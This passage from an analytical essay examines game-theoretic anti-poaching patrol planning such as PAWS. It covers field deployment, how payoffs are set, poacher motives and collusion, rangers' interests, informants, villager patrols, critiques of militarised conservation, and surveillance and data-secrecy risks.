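A direct comparison is possible where offences are frequent and easy to count. Perrault and colleagues describe a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles metro in 2013 that compared game-theoretic patrols for fare evaders with the usual ones. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting officers, so the researchers built a planner that could adjust to interruptions. Officers using it caught significantly more fare evaders. The result supports the planner as a whole, but the trial measured catches, not whether fewer people travelled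 without a ticket. Such a test is harder in parks, where rangers may find only a handful of snares in a month and miss most of the rest.

### The plan to reach 800 parks

The researchers planned to expand PAWS well before these trials were complete. In 2016, Fang and colleagues expected Armorway, a security-games company, to take over maintaining and expanding it that spring. They also suggested building it into SMART, the patrol-record software, so that rangers would not need a second device. By 2019, Gholami's thesis mentioned deployment at 600 national parks in the near future, while Xu and colleagues expected SMART to include PAWS within a year. This would make PAWS available to the more than 800 protected areas that used SMART at the time, whether or not they had agreed to use PAWS.

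In an undated account of a field visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, SMART's programme manager writes that a beta version of PAWS is available for testing with SMART 7. The account describes a map of predicted risk but no game-theoretic routes, so SMART seems to have received mainly the forecasting part of PAWS.

Rio Bravo covers about 1,050 square kilometres and was the first PAWS site in Latin America. Rangers already knew some of the areas that the map marked as high-risk, while others were away from their trails. On patrol with the visitors, they recorded hunting baits and signs of illegal logging. The account does not compare high-risk and low-risk areas. The visit also raised a new problem. Hunters at Rio Bravo use guns instead of snares, and the earlier trials had mostly tested whether PAWS could predict snaring.

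Rangers still use SMART. WWF (2025) describes them using it to track black rhinos in Namibia and to plan work against a tiger-poaching hotspot in Bhutan. In 2026, SMART formed an alliance with EarthRanger, a platform for monitoring wildlife and receiving reports from the field in real time. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that some conservation groups had struggled to choose between the two or ended up using both. There seems to be no published count of parks that use PAWS routinely, and the wide use of SMART is weak evidence of how many rangers patrol with PAWS forecasts.

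In 2025, Kong and colleagues in the Harvard group behind PAWS announced pilots of WildFlow, their newer forecasting model, in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria. They intend to hide the risk classes from rangers again, but this time to keep patrol effort similar across the classes and measure snares found per kilometre, which would fix the main weakness of the earlier Murchison Falls trial. They will add WildFlow to SMART only if the results are conclusive. The pilots will again test the forecast, so even a clear success would not show whether poachers respond to patrols as the game assumes.

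## What the game leaves out about people

Whoever sets the payoffs decides the purpose of the patrols. The basic game assumes that these payoffs belong to a single defender, that rangers carry out the defender's plan, and that each poacher decides alone whether an attack is worth the risk.

### Who fills in the payoff table

PAWS based its payoffs on animal density, distance and a fixed fine, and later planners have set payoffs in much the same way. In *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) planned patrols for a forest in northeast China where tigers live. They estimated the poacher's reward in each area from the density of roe deer, sika deer and wild boar, and set the defender's loss to the same number. They set the poacher's penalty and the defender's reward for stopping him to 10 everywhere, reasoning that he faces the same fine wherever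 he is caught.

That explains why the reward for stopping an attack is the same everywhere, but not why it is 10. If the animals in an area are worth 5, a defender who stops one attack there and misses two has a total payoff of zero. The table also doesn't include a payoff for a tiger caught in a snare set for deer.

In *Optimal patrol routes*, Haas and Ferreira (2018) let the anti-poaching commander of a rhino reserve decide how much it matters for a patrol to pass close to live rhinos, fresh carcasses and known poachers' routes. This makes the choice of values visible, but the commander represents only the reserve's interests. Neither model includes a penalty for a family losing its meat, a patrol searching an innocent person or a ranger getting hurt.

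Rewarding the defender for catching poachers can also lead to strange plans. In simulations in *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020), the defender sometimes had enough patrols to cover every target but did better by holding some back, which lured poachers to a target where she gained from catching them. A manager who cares only about keeping animals alive can avoid this by giving catches a value of zero, as in the two-cell game.

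### Hunters who cannot afford to stay at home

Some poachers hunt to feed their families, some sell meat or skins, and some work for organised groups that supply horn or ivory to distant buyers. PAWS represents differences between poachers as different weights on the same three factors, but poachers also differ in what happens to them if they don't hunt.

In the two-cell game, the poacher cannot stay at home. If he could, a day at home might be worth 0 to a commercial hunter and −3 to a man whose family goes hungry.

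| | Home is worth 0 | Home is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest penalty with which one patrol can keep him at home | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Defender's loss if the penalty is 4 | 0 | 1.25 |

With a penalty of 4, the defender covers A 62.5% of the time, which makes each cell worth −0.25 to either man. The commercial hunter stays at home. The hungry man goes to B, because −0.25 is better than the −3 he gets by staying at home. More than doubling the penalty would stop him, and so would food or paid work that raised the value of staying at home to 0. The standard game leaves out the value of staying at home, so a planner can't use the game to compare spending on patrols with spending on food.

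Duffy, Massé and colleagues (2019), in *Why we must question the militarisation of conservation*, cite a study suggesting that, for ivory, campaigns to reduce demand combined with support for livelihoods worked better than extra enforcement alone.

The rewards are much larger for rhino poachers. Haas and Ferreira report an estimated 4,413 illegal entries by individuals into South Africa's Kruger National Park in 2014 and 202 arrests, or a 4.6% chance of arrest per entry. If every entry without an arrest ended in a kill, poaching would be profitable unless a man lost about 21 times as much from an arrest as he earned from a successful trip. Many trips fail, so the true ratio is lower. A typical party had a shooter, a water carrier and a man to carry the horn and axe. But an organiser who can easily replace an arrested carrier may hardly be affected by the penalty.

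Haas and Ferreira give an example of how much the patrol plan can depend on what poachers are assumed to want. When anti-poaching staff judged that poachers mainly wanted to avoid rangers, the program chose one of four patrol routes 45% of the time. The program then re-estimated the poachers' priorities from two carcasses, and the new estimate gave little weight to avoiding rangers. This cut the route's probability to 10%, a large change to base on so little evidence.

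They also tested the planner on three years of records from a private reserve, where they defined five types of poacher by where each would enter. In half of the months, at least one planned route would have passed within 533 metres of a place where poachers killed a rhino that month. For patrols sent to the most recent carcass, the figure was 2,788 metres. But the planner had five routes a month, while the carcass-based method had one. The researchers also had no records of live rhinos, so they gave the planner slightly shifted carcass locations for the time before each rhino died, which in effect gave it the approximate sites of the kills in advance.

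### Poachers who cooperate

Poachers may share transport, storage, buyers or information about patrols. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) proposed breaking up such partnerships by appealing to each partner's self-interest. Gholami's thesis describes a version in which two poachers each hunt in their own half of a park. If both agree to cooperate, they split their combined earnings equally and receive a bonus for each successful attack.

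Suppose two poachers, each working one half of a park, expect to earn 2 each alone, and cooperation adds 1 to their total. Sharing equally gives each of them 2.5, so both agree. If the defender moves some patrols from one half to the other, so that one poacher expects 3 alone and the other expects 1, sharing still gives each of them 2.5, and the first poacher refuses. To prevent cooperation, the defender has to make the gap between what they expect to earn alone larger than the expected bonus, and the uneven patrols leave one half of the park more exposed.

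Gholami tested the idea in an online game with 700 people. Each player saw a map of hippos and patrol coverage and decided whether to cooperate with a computer-controlled partner called Bob. Players in the better half became gradually less willing to cooperate as the gap between the halves grew, whereas cooperation between perfectly rational players would have stopped abruptly once the gap was large enough. Players in the worse half almost always offered to cooperate.

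The defender lost less with a plan based on how players had behaved than with plans designed for rational poachers, and the difference was significant in six of eight comparisons. But breaking up more partnerships did not always help. With one layout of animals, the defender lost less with a moderate gap than with a large one, even though more players cooperated when the gap was moderate.

Players could not talk to Bob, who was a stranger to them. Real partners may be brothers, or may owe money to the same middleman, and a poacher who earns more alone this month might still share to keep a partner for next year. The method also relies on each poacher staying in his own half. If the worse-off poacher can cross over, the uneven patrols leave a weakly guarded area that both can exploit.

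### Rangers with interests of their own

At Sabi Sand, some rangers helped poachers by telling them where rhinos and patrols were. The standard game cannot represent such a ranger because it treats the whole patrol force as the defender.

Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, study several defenders who guard the same targets but value them differently. These games may have no exact equilibrium. If every defender wants every attack to fail, there is always an approximate equilibrium, in which no defender can gain more than a tiny amount by changing her plan. But if one defender wants an attack to succeed, as a ranger paid for each rhino killed would, there may not be even an approximate equilibrium.

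Small departures from a patrol plan can greatly increase the defender's loss. In the two-cell game, suppose the roster sends a team to A two days in three, but the team stays away on one in ten of those days, so A is actually covered 60% of the time. A poacher who notices goes to A, and the defender loses 2.4 instead of 1.33. The result is the same whether the team took a bribe, feared an armed gang or thought it had a better plan. The defender could protect herself against occasional absences by scheduling more days in A than the ideal plan requires, but this won't help if the team tells the poacher which days it will miss.

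Rangers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. Duffy and colleagues describe rangers in Kruger who face attacks and suffer from stress disorders. A randomised schedule does not account for a warning that arrived that morning, and experienced rangers may also know things that the model leaves out. Haas and Ferreira doubt that a commander would ever approve routes chosen purely at random. GPS tracks can show how often teams depart from the plan, so planners can use the actual coverage.

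Rangers and managers also respond to how their employers judge them. According to Duffy and colleagues, Kruger came to judge managers only by whether they reduced the number of rhinos killed per day. They argue that this kind of pressure can lead to excessive force, and cite officials who say that rangers there spend 90% of their time on rhino poachers at the expense of other conservation work. Paying a team for each snare it finds would create a different problem, because the team would prefer a valley full of antelope snares to one with a single elephant snare, and would lose income if its patrols deterred poachers. A patrol plan meant to save animals won't work well if rangers earn more by doing something else.

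### Tips from informants

People who live near a park often know who hunts there. In the game by Huang and colleagues, the defender chooses which informants to recruit, then sends patrols based on their tips. Each informant has some chance of learning about and reporting an attack by each poacher he knows. If one informant reports 50% of a poacher's attacks and another reports 40%, the defender hears of 70%.

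The defender also learns something when no report comes in. If that poacher goes hunting half the time and nobody reports him, the chance that he is out falls from 50% to 23%. The defender adds up the attacks she expects at each target, multiplies that number by what a patrol there would gain her per attack, and covers the targets with the highest results. Choosing the best group of informants is harder, because an informant's value depends on who the others know. Recruiting the most useful informant first, then the next most useful, does not always produce the best group.

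Poachers may notice that patrols often appear where they hunt, so the model allows several levels of reasoning. At the lowest level, poachers respond only to routine patrols. At the next level, they respond to the combined coverage from routine patrols and tips, which changes where they hunt and therefore the tips defenders receive. At the highest level, the pattern of attacks is consistent with the coverage it produces.

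In simulations on random games, more informants helped the defender, but they helped less as she gained patrols. She did slightly worse against a poacher who took informants into account than against one who did not. This result assumes that each poacher goes hunting with a fixed probability, so tips can only change where he goes. In the two-cell game, suppose an informant reports half of the poacher's trips and the patrol always goes to the reported cell. A poacher who doesn't know about the informant goes to B as before, and the defender's loss falls from 1.33 to 0.67. If he knows, each cell is worth −0.67 to him. If he can stay home for a payoff of 0, he does, and the defender loses nothing. She may therefore gain by letting poachers know that informants exist, as long as nobody learns who they are.

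Huang and colleagues assume that every tip is correct and that the park manager has a list of potential poachers. But a patrol that follows a false tip leaves another place unguarded. In the two-cell game, if the poacher attacks the other cell when a tip is false, a tip that names B is worth following only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. A tip that names A needs to be only more than 25% likely, because a successful attack there does three times as much damage. A poacher's cousin who wanted to mislead the rangers would therefore do best to name B.

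In one example, recruiting an informant costs a third as much as adding a patrol, but that price leaves out what may happen if the neighbours find out. Duffy and colleagues report that informant networks have spread mistrust within communities, and that intelligence-led conservation has stirred up local tensions that ended in violent attacks.

### Residents on patrol

Residents can also look for snares themselves. In the Chinese forest that Wu and colleagues studied, each villager patrols one area of four square kilometres at least twice a week for the whole season, since a fixed area is easier to combine with other work. Professional rangers move between areas. The model adds their contributions:

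- coverage of an area = ranger effectiveness × ranger effort + villager effectiveness × number of villagers, up to a maximum of 1

The villagers' areas are fixed, so the rangers fill the gaps around them. Adding a villager with an effectiveness of 0.3 to the two-cell game lowers the defender's loss from 1.33 to 0.93, whichever cell she patrols. If she patrols A, the ranger team goes there 47% of the time. If she patrols B, the team goes to A 77% of the time. Total coverage is 77% in A and 53% in B in both cases. Where villagers patrol starts to matter when there are so many that some areas have more coverage than they need, because rangers can't move the surplus elsewhere.

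Nobody knew how effective the rangers and villagers in the forest were, so the researchers tried 45 combinations of assumed values for their effectiveness. The model's plan improved the defender's expected payoff by 26% to 153% over the existing patrols, with an average of 83%. These figures come from the same model that chose the plan, so they don't show that rangers would find more snares. The advice to increase or reduce patrols in certain areas is more convincing where it was the same for all 45 combinations.

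The advice on hiring depends much more on the unknown numbers. A ranger costs three times as much as a villager. If a ranger's effectiveness is 0.8 and a villager's is 0.2, extra money should go first to rangers, but if the values are 0.6 and 0.4, all of it should go to villagers. Wu and colleagues plan to measure effectiveness with a competition to find poaching tools in known locations, much like the Cambodian snare experiment.

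Game models that combine ranger and villager patrols assume that the two groups cooperate fully. A villager who finds a neighbour's snare may prefer to leave it there, and the neighbour can see when she leaves on patrol. Still, paying residents to patrol could reduce poaching in a way the models don't count, because a household with a patrol wage has less need to poach.

### The case against armed protection

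Duffy and colleagues consider militarised conservation fundamentally unjust even where it saves animals, so their objection goes beyond how parks direct their patrols. They argue that many people became poachers when colonial governments outlawed their hunting, and that the resentment this caused is one reason young men still take up poaching. Armed patrols, informants and raids on homes add to that resentment without addressing the poverty behind much of the hunting. These methods can also make parks lose the support of the people on whom conservation depends in the long run.

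In *Wars over Wildlife*, Dickman and Johnson cite reports that rangers in India's Kaziranga National Park had orders to shoot poachers on sight and that 50 poachers died there between 2014 and 2017. In a security game, such a policy would appear only as a larger penalty for the attacker. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 in the two-cell game lowers the defender's loss from 1.33 to 1.08. The payoff table has no entry for the harm to people, so a planner who looked only at the defender's payoff would always accept a harsher penalty.

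The Mongabay commentary *Attacks on militarized conservation are naive* (2017) argues that wildlife deserves the same protection as other resources and that following the critics' advice would speed up extinctions. Extinction is a serious concern where armed gangs hunt the last animals of a species, but it doesn't justify using the same militarized methods against a man snaring antelope.

A better reply from patrol planners is that a good forecast can help the same number of rangers remove more snares without using more force. Rangers usually find a snare while its owner is away, so nobody has to be hurt or arrested. The reply is convincing about violence if the park uses the forecast this way, but the same map can also guide an ambush, and rangers looking for snares sometimes meet poachers, as they did in Srepok. The reply doesn't address the complaint about justice, because a family that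 depends on the meat loses it whether rangers take the snare or arrest the hunter.

### Watching people

Patrol planning also relies on data about people, which cameras and drones often collect without their consent. *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes how camera traps in north Indian forests photograph women gathering forest products, which can be culturally unacceptable and distressing. Other residents use the forest as a toilet, and cameras may push them into places where they are more likely to meet dangerous animals. The paper also mentions unpublished evidence that carrying a tracking device can distress conservation staff. Most green security models depend on such devices to record where patrols went.

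Data collected for one purpose can easily end up serving another. Sandbrook and colleagues cite a survey of camera-trap researchers who had photographed illegal activity. More than half had given pictures to the authorities, although most of their projects were never meant to detect people. Only 27% had planned in advance what to do.

Sandbrook and colleagues accept that law enforcement may need to watch people without their consent, but ask that surveillance be legal, proportionate to the threat, and no more intrusive than necessary. By that standard, keeping a list of suspected poachers and everyone they know might be justified to protect the last rhinos in a reserve, but would be hard to justify for common antelope. Because patrol records are biased, forecasts based on them may also keep sending rangers back to search people from the same village.

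*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* warns that people often present AI systems as neutral even though the systems embed ethical and political assumptions, and that there is little oversight of whose values they reflect. In a security game, those values are easy to find because they are in the payoff table. Before calculating a plan, a park could show residents the table and ask what is missing.

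### Maps that poachers would want

The data needed for a good patrol plan would also help a poacher. Haas and Ferreira recommend updating the list of live rhino locations every three or four days and sending the chosen route to each team member's radio. Anyone who can copy the list and the route knows where the rhinos are and where the patrol will be.

A map of predicted poaching is less obviously dangerous, but it can help poachers guess where rangers will be, because rangers tend to go where the predicted risk is high. Suppose poachers know so little about the two cells that they choose between them at random. The defender then does best to guard A every day, and loses 1 on average. If a poacher sees the map and guesses that the patrol will be in A, he goes to B and the defender loses 2. The standard game leaves out most of this danger because it assumes that poachers already know what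 each target is worth and how often rangers cover it.

WILDLABS (2015) published an article complaining that reviews of conservation technology ignored every social risk except data reaching criminals. Parks take that risk seriously. Wu and colleagues, for example, withheld their raw data on animals and past patrols. A park can also give each team only its own route, delay releasing animal positions and delete records it no longer needs.

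But secrecy makes the plans harder to check. Outside researchers can't repeat the Chinese calculation without the patrol and animal data, and residents can't point out mistakes about their village in a risk map they can't see. Parks could reduce this problem by publishing the payoffs, the rules for using force and old patrol results, while keeping current animal locations and future routes secret.
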